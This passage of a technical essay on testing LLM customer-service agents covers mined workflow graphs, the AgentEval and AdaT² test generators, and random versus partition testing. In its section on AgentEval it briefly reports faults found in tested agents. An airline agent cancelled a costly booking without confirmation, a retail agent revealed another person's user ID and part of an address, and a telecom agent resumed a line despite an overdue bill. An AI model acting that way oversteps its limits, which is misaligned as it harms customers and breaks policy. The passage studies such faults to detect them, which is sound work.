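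Process-mining tools usually let the user hide rare activities and edges to make the graph readable. van der Aalst (2019), in *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, warns that this can mislead. In one of his examples, all 1,000 cases go from activity $a$ to activity $c$, but half pass through $b$ on the way. When the user hides $b$, most commercial tools show only 500 moves from $a$ to $c$, omitting the cases that passed through $b$. For a tester, the bigger problem is that hiding rare edges removes rare branches. In 1,000 refund dialogues, a threshold of ten occurrences would normally delete the manager's denial, which would occur about four times.

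### Paths that never occurred

Take the version of the refund workflow in which small refunds go to the customer's card and large ones go by bank transfer. A tester collects 100 successful refunds. In 90 of them, the agent asks the customer to confirm and pays to her card. In the other 10, it reports the manager's approval, asks her to confirm and pays by bank transfer. Mining gives these counts:

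| From | To | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ask to confirm | 90 |
| Start | report approval | 10 |
| Report approval | ask to confirm | 10 |
| Ask to confirm | pay to card | 90 |
| Ask to confirm | pay by bank transfer | 10 |

The conversations followed only two of the graph's four paths. The other two, a bank transfer without approval and a card payment after approval, are the infeasible paths from the section on enumeration. They appear because both kinds of refund share one "ask to confirm" node, which keeps no record of the earlier steps. If the tester treated the counts as branch probabilities, these two paths would make up 18% of dialogues.

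A faulty agent could produce the same table. Suppose 80 customers get a card payment without approval, 10 get a bank transfer without approval, and 10 get a card payment after approval. Every count stays the same, although 20 of the 100 refunds follow a forbidden path. *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data* (2026) treats this problem mathematically. Different processes can produce the same table because it records only how often one activity follows another.

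Flexible ordering also creates false loops. If the agent sometimes asks for the order ID before the reason for the return, and sometimes after it, the graph has an edge in each direction. It then contains paths that alternate endlessly between the two questions, even though the agent asked each one only once per conversation. Van der Aalst simulated 10,000 cases of a process with only seven activities and three parallel branches, and obtained an almost fully connected graph.

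A tester could avoid false paths by keeping a separate node for every distinct history, but that graph would contain only sequences already seen. Cho and colleagues merge nodes instead, which allows some false paths but lets the graph represent new conversations. On the datasets they checked, their graphs still rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled real ones. Some of the extra paths are valid but untried, so it seems best to treat them all as candidate tests and leave them out of the coverage denominator until someone confirms that they are feasible.

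### Why a mined graph cannot serve as an oracle

A mined graph describes what the agent did, including its faults. If the agent issued a refund without confirmation, that behavior would become one more item for the tests to cover, as it would with AgentAssay's decision paths. Lin and colleagues therefore use their graph only to choose tests, and a separate judge model decides whether the agent passed.

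Mining can help test correctness if someone has already checked the conversations. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, merge 2 to 10 runs known to be correct and look for dominators, the steps that every path to the end must include. A new run fails if it misses one. In a small controlled study of an agent operating a code editor, three correct runs were enough to classify the other 25 without error.

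The person who selected the runs decided which ones were correct, and the dominators capture only part of that knowledge. In the refund workflow, the confirmation dominates "refunded", so this method would catch an agent that skipped it. The manager step doesn't dominate "refunded", because small refunds don't need a manager's approval, so an agent that paid $350 without approval would pass.

A mined graph may still be usable after the agent's model changes. Cho and colleagues built one graph from the τ²-bench trajectories of four models and could replay each model's trajectories on it. They conclude that the graph depends more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the model. They may be right, but trajectories should replay well on a graph that already includes that model's moves. Building the graph from three models' trajectories and replaying the fourth's would be a stronger test.

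### AgentEval and its tests at each node

AgentEval can only start a new conversation, send messages and read the replies. It explores an agent in 12 sessions of up to six turns each, or 16 sessions of up to ten turns for the larger banking agent. The first four sessions follow a fixed plan. AgentEval asks what the agent can do in one, completes an ordinary request in each of two others, and repeats an earlier request in another to see if the agent handles it consistently. After that, a planning model reads the earlier conversations and picks something they haven't covered well. Targeting these gaps lets AgentEval use few sessions, but it doesn't guarantee finding every branch.

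The tests target workflow boundaries, the points where a correct agent must check something before it continues. The latest version of AgentEval goes through the nodes of the mined graph a few at a time and prompts a language model to write tests, up to 50 per agent, that disturb the conversation at those nodes. The customer might skip a required step, give an incomplete value or say yes before the agent has asked anything. If the node is deep in the workflow, the test first replays the route to it.

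Lin and colleagues ran this on the airline, retail, telecom and banking agents of τ³-bench, with five repetitions. An auditor model with access to each agent's source code, policy and database discarded invalid tests and grouped those that tested the same boundary. They compared AgentEval with three other ways of writing the tests, all based on the same kind of exploration. One gave the generator a text summary of the graph but no target nodes, another gave it only the conversations, and the third also told it to disturb a randomly chosen turn. The table shows the mean number of distinct boundaries and the standard deviation between repetitions:

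| Agent | Tests at each node | Graph summary | Conversations only | Random turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 ± 6.2 | 41.0 ± 6.4 | 36.4 ± 3.8 | 31.2 ± 5.3 |
| Retail | 42.6 ± 6.2 | 35.6 ± 6.7 | 36.2 ± 3.1 | 31.6 ± 3.2 |
| Telecom | 38.8 ± 4.1 | 36.8 ± 5.2 | 38.2 ± 5.8 | 28.0 ± 4.7 |
| Banking | 42.4 ± 3.4 | 37.4 ± 3.0 | 39.0 ± 4.1 | 36.2 ± 7.0 |

These are counts, with no known total to divide by, so they don't show what share of the boundaries the tests missed.

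Tests at each node covered 6.2 to 14.8 more boundaries than tests at random turns. The difference is more than three standard errors for airline, retail and telecom, and a little under two for banking, so the advantage over random turns is probably real. The advantage over prompting with the conversations alone is less certain. It is 9.6 boundaries for airline but only 0.6 for telecom, where results vary by far more than that between repetitions. The small advantage for telecom is a little surprising, because Kang and colleagues found that the order of steps matters most in that domain.

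The results for actual faults look quite different. Lin and colleagues checked by hand the test runs that the auditor had marked as revealing a fault, and confirmed 43 of 81 for AgentEval. The confirmed runs per repetition were:

| Agent | Tests at each node | Graph summary | Conversations only | Random turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Retail | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
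| Telecom | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Banking | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Total | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 |

The totals of 8.6 and 7.8 are too close to show which method is better. If the four agents' results vary independently, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7, roughly twice the difference. AgentEval's lead comes entirely from retail and telecom, and random turns did slightly better on the other two agents. The figures count runs, and several runs may reveal the same fault.

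The experiment therefore supports the claim that node targets spread tests over more boundaries, but it doesn't show that they find more faults than random turns. Of the four methods, random turns covered the fewest boundaries in every domain but found the second-most faults, so the number of boundaries covered is a poor guide to the number of faults found. With so few faults, this could be chance. It could also be that testing the same boundary repeatedly is useful, because an agent may respect it in one run and violate it in the next.

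AgentEval also writes functional tests, which replay successful requests from the exploration and don't use the graph. These tests revealed a confirmed fault in 43 runs, the same number as the boundary tests. They covered between 72% (banking) and 95% (airline and retail) of the behaviours documented for each agent. Exploring without the four fixed sessions changed coverage by only about three percentage points, and retail coverage was slightly higher without them, so the benefit of these sessions is doubtful.

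Some of the faults were serious. After a customer gave a reason for cancelling an $8,872 booking, the airline agent cancelled it without asking her first, and she withdrew the request in her next message. The retail agent refused to discuss another person's order but revealed the owner's user ID and part of the address. A functional test found that the telecom agent had resumed a suspended line although a $425 bill was overdue.

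Since the agents had few known faults, Lin and colleagues also planted some. The tests detected an average of 28.0 of 32 faults in the agents' instructions and 17.0 of 29 in their tools. Tool faults were harder to detect because an agent sometimes worked out the right value from context, or noticed the problem and passed the customer to a human. These rates somewhat overstate how well the tests detect faults overall, because Lin and colleagues planted each fault in a rule or tool that an existing test already used. The rates also don't measure how many faults lie in parts of the agent that no test uses.

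### AdaT² and tests for single conditions

Much of the same team has since argued that graph nodes are the wrong targets. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, make three criticisms:

- One node can contain several boundaries, and the graph doesn't record what the agent should do at any of them. In the refund workflow, a node labelled "refuse refund" might combine orders that are too old with denials by the manager. The generator has to choose between them and guess the expected behaviour.
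- The number of nodes and edges limits the number of targets.
- AgentEval chooses all its targets before it runs any test, so early results can't influence later choices.

AdaT² replaces nodes with statements. Each statement gives one condition and the behaviour that should follow, such as "if the customer bought the item more than 30 days ago, the agent refuses the refund". A language model extracts the statements from the agent's replies, which is possible because agents often explain their refusals. The method assumes that the agent mostly follows its policy, because a wrong explanation would produce a statement that expects the wrong behaviour.

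A plain test checks one statement directly, while a transformed test combines that statement with one of 91 general instructions, such as leaving out a required input or setting a number to zero. The transformed request can then fall on the other side of the condition, for example by involving a recent order instead of an old one, or fall under a different condition.

In the retail domain, there were 126 statements, which gives

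$$126 \times 91 = 11{,}466$$

pairs, and AdaT² tries at most 400 of them. For each attempt, it first picks the statement whose text is least similar to those that already have a transformed test. It then picks the instruction with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = q(\theta) \times q(\mu) \times 0.5^{m}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the probability that the instruction applies to a statement, and $\mu$ is the expected reward from a test that uses it. Both values are unknown, so AdaT² uses $q$, an optimistic estimate from the upper end of the plausible range. An instruction with few attempts has a wide range, which raises its estimate, so it can still be chosen. Bayes-UCB, an algorithm for choosing between options with unknown rewards, uses the same idea. The last factor halves the score for each of the $m$ earlier attempts with the same instruction, which encourages variety.

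The reward is 1 if the agent passes the test, 0.5 if the verdict is inconclusive and 0 if the agent fails. Lin and colleagues chose this rule because a failure may also come from a defective test or a mistake by the judge. The rule seems odd because it discourages instructions that make the agent fail, and the purpose of testing is to find failures. But it did little obvious harm in practice, since 10 of the 12 confirmed faults came from transformed tests.

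The AdaT² paper compares its method with its own re-implementation of AgentEval, using the same exploration and generator for both. The seeded faults come from eight versions each of the airline and retail agents, with one passage of the agent's policy rewritten in each version.

| Agent | Method | Tests | Expected behaviour backed by the agent's materials | Boundaries | Tested on both sides | Confirmed faults | Seeded faults detected |
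|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | AdaT² | 300 | 83% | 75 | 13 | 1 | 8 of 8 |
| Airline | AgentEval | 90 | 56% | 71 | 7 | 3 | 5 of 8 |
| Retail | AdaT² | 276 | 77% | 71 | 15 | 9 | 4 of 8 |
| Retail | AgentEval | 83 | 66% | 70 | 7 | 1 | 2 of 8 |
| Telecom | AdaT² | 300 | 63% | 77 | 7 | 1 | not tested |
| Telecom | AgentEval | 86 | 48% | 64 | 1 | 1 | not tested |
| Banking | AdaT² | 300 | 82% | 147 | 11 | 1 | not tested |
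| Banking | AgentEval | 91 | 68% | 82 | 19 | 1 | not tested |

AdaT² detected more seeded faults, but AgentEval's suites had fewer than a third as many tests. For three of the airline faults that AgentEval missed, its suite had only 0, 3 and 1 tests covering an affected boundary, while AdaT²'s had 7, 13 and 13. A larger AgentEval suite would probably have narrowed the gap in seeded faults detected. On the original agents, AdaT² revealed 12 confirmed faults with 1,176 tests and AgentEval revealed 6 with 350, so AgentEval found more per test. Neither comparison is precise, because each method had only one suite per domain and nine of AdaT²'s 12 confirmed faults came from retail.

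### Node targets against condition targets

The first criticism has the best support. Between 22% and 36% of AgentEval's tests were valid but expected something that the agent's instructions, code and knowledge base don't require, compared with 3% to 12% for AdaT². Most of these expectations were general conversational good manners, such as asking for a missing value. These tests can still be reasonable, but a failure is harder to report as a fault if no rule requires the behaviour.

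The second criticism partly reflects how Lin and colleagues set up the comparison. Their re-implementation of AgentEval generated at most one test for each node and edge, whereas the original returns to the same nodes until it has 50 tests, and a tester could continue to 300. Comparing the methods with equal numbers of tests would show how much of AdaT²'s advantage comes from the conditions and how much from the extra tests.

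A third method in the same study asked the generator to write boundary tests from the conversations, without nodes or statements. It detected six of the seeded airline faults and one of the retail faults. For equal numbers of tests, it covered at least as many boundaries as AdaT²'s plain tests. However, it stopped after 83 to 126 tests, when the generator found no more tests that the conversations supported. This suggests that the extra tests matter a lot, and that a list of conditions may be useful mainly because it lets the tester write more of them.

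Adapting to earlier results, the subject of the third criticism, seems to help only a little. To write 50 transformed tests, AdaT² needed about 52 attempts in the airline domain and 53 in retail, compared with 75 and 71 when pairs were chosen at random. A version that never learned from its results needed 55 and 52, so most of the saving came from the initial ranking of the instructions. That version's share of valid tests was eight percentage points lower than AdaT²'s in the airline domain, but it added about as many boundaries.

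AdaT² had a higher proportion of inconclusive test runs than AgentEval in every domain, reaching 22% in telecom. Both methods tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of their boundaries, so for most conditions they couldn't show whether the agent tells the two cases apart.

Graph targets still have an advantage over a list of conditions. A condition specifies when the agent should refuse, but the tester also has to bring the conversation to that point, and the graph records a route that has worked before. The graph also records order, which matters for the order-ID fault because it requires a retry, then an approval, then a refund, and no single condition describes that sequence. AgentEval wouldn't reliably find this fault either, because it requires only one route to each node and may reach the refund without a retry. To find it reliably, a tester would have to remove the false paths from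 the mined graph and choose which of the remaining paths to test.

The two kinds of target combine fairly well, because the tester can take routes from the graph and expected behaviour from the statements, preferably after checking the statements against the written policy. Statements can also help repair an incomplete graph. If the refund agent tells a customer that amounts over $200 need a manager's approval and the tester's graph has no such branch, either the graph is missing a condition or the agent has made one up.

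## Directed coverage compared with random sampling

A tester can direct dialogues at chosen paths or sample dialogues in the proportions found among real customers. Directed testing is better for finding faults on rare paths, while sampling is better for estimating how often customers will meet a fault. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call these two approaches debug testing and operational testing in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*.

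Frankl and colleagues warn that debug testing can waste effort on failures that almost never occur in use. Suppose the refund agent mishandles half of all manager denials and also misunderstands a phrasing that 2% of customers use. Fixing the misunderstanding would help about ten times as many customers, because the denial fault affects only 0.2% of dialogues. But they deliberately leave out the cost of a failure. At the earlier figures of $350 for a wrong payout and $5 for extra support, the denial fault costs the shop about $68 per 100 dialogues, while the misunderstanding costs $10.

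Traffic sampling also requires knowing how often each kind of request occurs. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, note that a new product has no usage data, and that usage changes over time and differs between groups of users. A shop could estimate the frequencies from its human support staff's records, although customers may write differently to an agent.

### Reaching a rare branch

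Recall that a tester needs 765 traffic dialogues to reach the manager's denial with 95% probability. For a branch that occurs in any share $p$ of dialogues, the required number $n$ follows from

$$1-(1-p)^n \ge 0.95, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

One directed dialogue is enough if it follows its path. Even if only 70% of attempts reach the denial, three attempts have a 97% chance of reaching it at least once.

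### Three faults and 100 dialogues

Suppose the tester can afford 100 dialogues. Traffic sampling finds the fault that strikes half of manager denials with probability

$$1-(1-0.5\times0.0039)^{100} \approx 18\%.$$

The tester could instead run each of the five paths in the greedy covering set 20 times. One of these paths ends in a denial, so the suite misses the fault only if the agent behaves correctly in all 20 runs of that path. The probability of this is about one in a million.

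Traffic sampling is much more likely to include the misunderstood phrasing, assuming the phrasing can occur on any path. A hundred dialogues with fresh wordings include it with probability $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%. If the directed suite repeats one wording per path 20 times, it contains only five wordings, and the probability falls to $1-0.98^5$, or 10%. Writing a new wording for every run would raise the probability back to 87%, but only if the simulator uses the phrasing as often as real customers do. A language model that writes tidy, polite requests may never produce it.

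The five-path suite also never runs the ordinary path on which a customer accepts a small refund, although 67% of dialogues end this way. It still covers every branch, because it includes a large refund that the customer accepts and a small one that the customer declines. If the agent paid the wrong amount in a tenth of accepted small refunds and nowhere else, the suite could never find the fault. A hundred dialogues sampled at random from traffic would find it with a probability of 99.9%. The tester can avoid this gap by requiring every path, or just by adding the most common ones to the suite.

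### From test results to a failure rate for customers

A directed suite gives a misleading failure rate if the tester just counts failures. Suppose the agent fails on 50% of denials and 2% of everything else. If the tester runs the seven retry-free paths equally often, the expected failure rate is

$$\frac{0.50+6\times0.02}{7} \approx 8.9\%.$$

Real customers would experience

$$0.0039\times0.50+0.9961\times0.02 \approx 2.2\%.$$

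The tester can correct for this by weighting paths by traffic, just as with intents:

$$\hat F=\sum_i w_i \hat f_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of real dialogues that follow path $i$, and $\hat f_i$ is the share of its test runs that failed. This removes the bias if the test dialogues on each path resemble the real ones. It can't repair a suite that omits a common path, because there is no $\hat f_i$ to weight.

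Even with every path included, the corrected estimate may be imprecise. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat F)=\sum_i \frac{w_i^2 f_i(1-f_i)}{n_i},$$

where $f_i$ is the true failure rate on path $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of runs. A common path with few runs therefore dominates the error. The table shows how much the estimate changes if each path has 14 runs and one more of them fails. It counts dialogues with retries under the path they follow once the agent has found the order.

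| Path | Share of traffic | Effect of one more failure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Small refund, accepted | 66.9% | 4.8 |
| Old order, refused | 19.6% | 1.4 |
| Small refund, declined | 7.4% | 0.5 |
| Large refund, approved and accepted | 3.2% | 0.2 |
| Customer gives up | 2.2% | 0.2 |
| Large refund, denied | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| Large refund, approved but declined | 0.4% | 0.03 |

With the failure rates above, the reweighted estimate from the 98 directed dialogues has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. An estimate from 98 dialogues drawn at random from traffic would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The directed suite therefore estimates what customers experience only about as precisely as 31 traffic dialogues would.

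### Repeated runs

If the agent fails on only a share $f$ of its runs on a path, the formula for reaching a branch also gives the number of runs needed to see a failure. For a 5% failure rate, this is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

so the tester needs 59 runs. The table compares this with traffic sampling when the faulty path is the manager's denial:

| Failure rate on denials | Directed runs for 95% confidence | Traffic dialogues for 95% confidence |
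|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 765 |
| 50% | 5 | about 1,530 |
| 20% | 14 | about 3,830 |
| 10% | 29 | about 7,650 |
| 5% | 59 | about 15,310 |

The directed figures count only runs that reach the denial.

The same calculation gives a 95% upper limit of $1-0.05^{1/n}$ on the failure rate after $n$ runs without a failure. One successful run excludes only failure rates above 95%, so it is weak evidence that the agent is reliable on that path. Twenty successes lower the limit to 14%, and 59 lower it to 5%. Running each of the seven refund paths 59 times would take 413 dialogues.

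The 59 runs are usually more useful if each has a new wording and a new amount on the same branch, because they then measure the average failure rate over those variations. Repeating one wording and one order measures how the agent handles that particular case, so exact repeats are better for checking whether a fix for a known failure works.

### The debate over partition and random testing

Software researchers have argued about directed coverage and random sampling since the 1970s. Chen, Tse and Yu trace the argument to two books. A 1978 book recommended random testing for the final testing of a program, and a 1979 book called it "probably the poorest" method of designing tests.

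The papers that followed compare random testing with partition testing, which divides all possible inputs into classes and tests each class at least once. Path testing is an example, because all inputs that follow the same path form a class. If a program fails on a share $\theta$ of all inputs and a share $\theta_i$ of class $i$, the chances of finding at least one failure are

$$P_{\text{random}}=1-(1-\theta)^n, \qquad P_{\text{partition}}=1-\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{n_i},$$

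where $n_i$ is the number of tests in class $i$ and the $n_i$ add up to $n$.

In *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, Duran and Ntafos (1984) simulated programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on almost all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing, which ran one test per class, was only slightly better than random testing with the same number of tests. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. Random testing may therefore find more faults for the same money if dividing the inputs is expensive.

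In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) varied the settings of the original simulation because they suspected that its result depended on them. In one of the original settings, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. Across all their variations of the original model, random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing. The gap widened when they made failure-prone classes less likely to receive a random test. In the setting most favourable to partition testing, it found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%.

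Hamlet and Taylor concluded that dividing the inputs into classes helps only if it puts more tests where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that have failed before, changed late or worried a programmer. For a refund agent, the equivalents might be a branch with newly rewritten instructions, or one where human staff often make mistakes. They also warned against drawing confidence from a partition test that finds no failures. One successful test in each of 100 classes shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 25, however well the tester chose the classes.

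Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, compared partition testing with random testing mathematically instead of by simulation. They showed that partition testing can be better or worse, depending on how well its classes group the failures together. It is never worse if all classes have the same size and receive the same number of tests.

Chen, Tse and Yu describe a more general rule, which allows classes of different sizes. If the number of tests in each class is proportional to its size, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. No other allocation guarantees this for every program. For traffic sampling, the size of a class is its traffic share $w_i$, and the proof takes one line, because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean:

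$$\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{w_i} \le \sum_i w_i(1-\theta_i)=1-\theta.$$

Raising both sides to the power $n$ gives the chance of missing every failure, for partition testing on the left and random testing on the right.

Testing every path equally often can be less likely to detect a fault than running the same number of dialogues sampled at random from traffic. Suppose the agent fails on 15% of small accepted refunds and nowhere else, and that these failures affect 10% of all customers. A suite that runs each of seven paths 14 times misses the fault with probability $0.85^{14}$, or about 10%. A random sample of 98 dialogues from traffic misses it with probability $0.9^{98}$, or about three in 100,000.

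Strictly proportional testing is impossible with 100 refund dialogues, because the denial would get 0.39 of a dialogue. Chen, Tse and Yu recommend an algorithm that first gives every class one test and then repeatedly adds a test to the class with the fewest tests relative to its size. For 100 refund dialogues, this gives:

- 64 small refunds that the customer accepts
- 19 refusals of old orders
- 8 small refunds that the customer declines
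- 4 large refunds that a manager approves and the customer accepts
- 3 customers who give up
- 1 manager's denial
- 1 approved refund that the customer declines

This is close to the earlier suggestion of giving every path one dialogue and dividing the rest by traffic. It raises the chance of finding the fault that occurs in half of all denials from 18% to 50%, and the reweighted failure rate is about as precise as one estimated from 100 dialogues sampled by traffic. Most of the improvement comes from guaranteeing one denial dialogue. Chen, Tse and Yu summarise an experiment on published programs with planted errors, in which dividing the inputs into equal-sized classes and testing each class once improved on random testing by only about 7.5% on average.

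### Uncertain failure rates and the price of a test

The early comparisons treated the failure rates as fixed numbers, although a tester doesn't know them. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, modelled them as random variables and found that this favours partition testing. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing with $k$ classes can be up to $k$ times as likely to find a failure as random testing.

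For example, suppose each of the refund workflow's seven paths independently has a 1% chance of being completely broken, and otherwise works perfectly. Seven directed dialogues, one per path, have a $1-0.99^7$, or 6.8%, chance of finding a broken path. Seven dialogues sampled at random from traffic have only about a 2.6% chance, because most are small accepted refunds and the seven cover only about 2.6 different paths on average. If nearly all customers followed a single path, the chance for random sampling would fall to about 1%, and directed testing would be almost seven times as likely to find a broken path.

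In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, Nair, James and colleagues (1998) had already defended partition testing against some of the earlier criticism. But none of these results show how much more effort a systematic test can take before random testing becomes the better choice.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much longer a systematic test can take than a random one before systematic testing loses its advantage. They assumed that systematic testing divides the inputs ideally, into classes in which either every input fails or none does. When the goal is to check classes that together contain 90% of all inputs, a systematic test can take up to about 4.1 times as long as a random one.

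For finding errors within a fixed budget, the limit depends on how rare the failing class is. Suppose the agent fails on every denial and nowhere else, and the budget pays for 100 traffic dialogues. These reach a denial with a probability of 32%. If directed dialogues cost $c$ times as much, the tester can run $100/c$ of them, each on a different one of the seven paths in random order. The two designs are equally good when

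$$\frac{100}{7c}=0.32, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \approx 44.$$

Directed dialogues are unlikely to cost much more than random ones. Both designs need model calls for the agent and the simulator, orders in the shop's database, and an oracle. A directed dialogue also needs the right fixture and perhaps some steering of the customer, but the tester can reuse most of this work. With ordinary programs, by contrast, a computer may run thousands of random tests in the time it takes to analyse one path.

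Hamlet and Taylor also pointed out that large-scale random testing needs an automatic way to judge the results. Directed tests of agents have an advantage here, because simple code can check more of the result when the path is known.

### Assumptions that carry over to agents

The formulas for finding a failure carry over fairly well to agents. In the original papers, $\theta_i$ is the share of a class's inputs on which the program fails. For an agent, it is the probability of failure on a path, given the variety of customers and the model's randomness. The formulas assume that tests are independent, which is reasonable if every dialogue starts afresh and has its own wording.

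An LLM agent can give different results when the same input is repeated. Böhme and Paul's ideal systematic method, which needs only one test per class, assumes that results are consistent, as does the model that Frankl and colleagues use. If a fault occurs in 5% of an agent's runs on a path, one test of that path has only a 5% chance of detecting it.

Most of the partition results also require classes that don't overlap. Complete paths meet this requirement because each dialogue that follows the procedure takes exactly one path, but branches don't, because one dialogue can take seven of them. The guarantee for proportional testing therefore applies to a suite divided by path, and not to a small set chosen only to cover the branches.

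Class sizes in a workflow also differ far more than in the early simulations. Duran and Ntafos drew the chance of hitting each class from a uniform distribution, so few classes were extremely rare. In the refund workflow, the most common path is about 190 times as frequent as the rarest. This makes directed testing more valuable than their results suggest, provided rare paths fail at least as often as common ones. That seems likely, though not certain, for steps that developers seldom see.

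Gutjahr's assumption of independent failure rates is more doubtful. Every path uses the same model and instructions, so an agent that skips the confirmation for small refunds may well skip it for large ones. The more strongly failure rates are correlated across paths, the less a tester gains from visiting them all.

Frankl and colleagues also assume that fixing one failure doesn't cause another. A change to an agent's prompt can affect every path, so paths that passed before the change may fail after it.

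### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

The partition debate compares ways of choosing tests. Another set of studies examines whether suites with higher code coverage actually detect more faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 suites by randomly selecting from the existing tests of five large Java programs. They measured three kinds of coverage and counted how many small planted faults each suite detected. Suites with higher coverage usually detected many more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and the number of faults detected was low to moderate.

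For the date library Joda Time, the correlation between coverage and fault detection fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero when suite size was held constant. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the kind of coverage. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor target for suite quality.

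*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, compared test suites from many projects. It found that statement coverage predicted the detection of planted faults better than block coverage or the stricter branch and path criteria did. But planted faults are usually small changes to a single place in the code, and many can be detected without a particular combination of steps. The result may therefore be weak evidence about faults that require one, such as the confusion of order IDs.

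Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that it is misleading to hold test set size constant when measuring the correlation between coverage and fault detection. Coverage and size rise together, so fixing size removes much of the variation in coverage and necessarily weakens the correlation. Developers also write tests to exercise particular behaviour, and the size of the suite follows from that rather than from a target such as 100 tests.

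A later, more direct comparison used 231 real faults. A program picked tests at random but kept only those that increased coverage. On average, the resulting suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. Selecting tests for coverage first and then for their ability to detect planted faults worked best.

This supports directed coverage more convincingly than a correlation would, because it compares two ways of choosing the same number of tests. However, when Chen, Gopinath and colleagues reduced a suite that detected a fault to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller suite often missed the fault. A tester who has covered every branch therefore still has reason to keep dialogues that add no coverage.

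There is less evidence for agents. In AgentEval's experiment, tests at random turns covered the fewest boundaries but found nearly as many faults as tests aimed at nodes. Scenario Studio greatly increased intent coverage, but this doesn't establish that its scenarios find more faults. A better experiment would give directed and traffic-based suites the same budget and count the distinct faults each finds, weighted by the cost of each fault.

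### Splitting a budget

Most testers want to find faults and also know how often customers will encounter them, so they need both directed tests and random samples. With a budget of 350 refund dialogues, a tester could sample them all from traffic or run each of the seven paths 50 times. The tester could also combine the two, with 59 runs of the denial path, five runs of each of the other six paths, and 261 dialogues sampled from traffic.

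| | All from traffic | 50 per path, one wording each | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a fault in half of denials | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Chance of finding a fault in 5% of denials | 7% | 92% | 95% |
| Chance of finding a phrasing fault in 2% of dialogues | over 99% | 13% | over 99% |
| Standard error of the customers' failure rate | 0.8 points | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |

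The last row uses the earlier failure rates of 50% on denials and 2% elsewhere. Its figures come from reweighted results for the second design and from the traffic dialogues alone for the split. The split is close to the best design in every row, because 59 directed runs are plenty for one rare path and losing a quarter of the traffic dialogues only slightly increases the estimate's error. The error for the second design is probably too low, since seven wordings can't represent all customers.

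The choice of 59 denials reflects the cost of a wrong payout. Chen, Tse and Yu report a result for suites in which no test fails. The tightest upper limit on the expected cost comes from giving each class a number of tests proportional to its traffic share times the cost of a failure. If a mistake costs $350 after a denial and $5 elsewhere, denials should receive

$$\frac{0.0039\times350}{0.0039\times350+0.9961\times5} \approx 22\%$$

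of the budget, or about 75 of the 350 dialogues. With ten expensive branches instead of one, 59 runs of each would exceed the budget. The tester could then run each 14 times, which is enough to reveal a 20% failure rate, and add runs wherever something looks wrong.

Another study that Chen, Tse and Yu summarise found that limited testing should favour the most frequent uses, while extensive testing for high reliability should be spread more evenly. With only 20 refund dialogues, for example, a tester could reasonably run each path once and sample the other 13 dialogues from traffic, which would give common paths more of the budget.

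The order of random and systematic tests also matters. Böhme and Paul designed a hybrid that begins with random tests, because most of the early ones discover something new, and switches to systematic tests when those are expected to discover more for the same effort. In 24,000 simulations, it roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods. A shop whose agent is already in use can complete the random stage with little extra work by matching recorded conversations to the workflow graph, then aim new tests at the paths customers haven't taken. Before launch, it is safer to begin with the branches where mistakes are expensive, since real customers would otherwise be the first to test them.

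The tester can also choose wordings that differ as much as possible from those already used. Chen, Tse and Yu describe a method called adaptive random testing, which generates several candidate tests and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. It needed far fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure in 9 of 12 programs (up to 50% fewer), because inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together. Phrasings that confuse an agent may also lie close together, although distance between sentences is harder to define than distance between numbers.

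The traffic dialogues used to estimate the failure rate should be new. If developers fix every failure in a sample and then rerun the same dialogues, the measured failure rate will be lower than the rate other customers experience. Hamlet and Taylor considered a release test built from old debugging tests particularly untrustworthy. It is best to keep the directed dialogues as a permanent suite, rerun them after every change, and draw a fresh traffic sample after the last fix.
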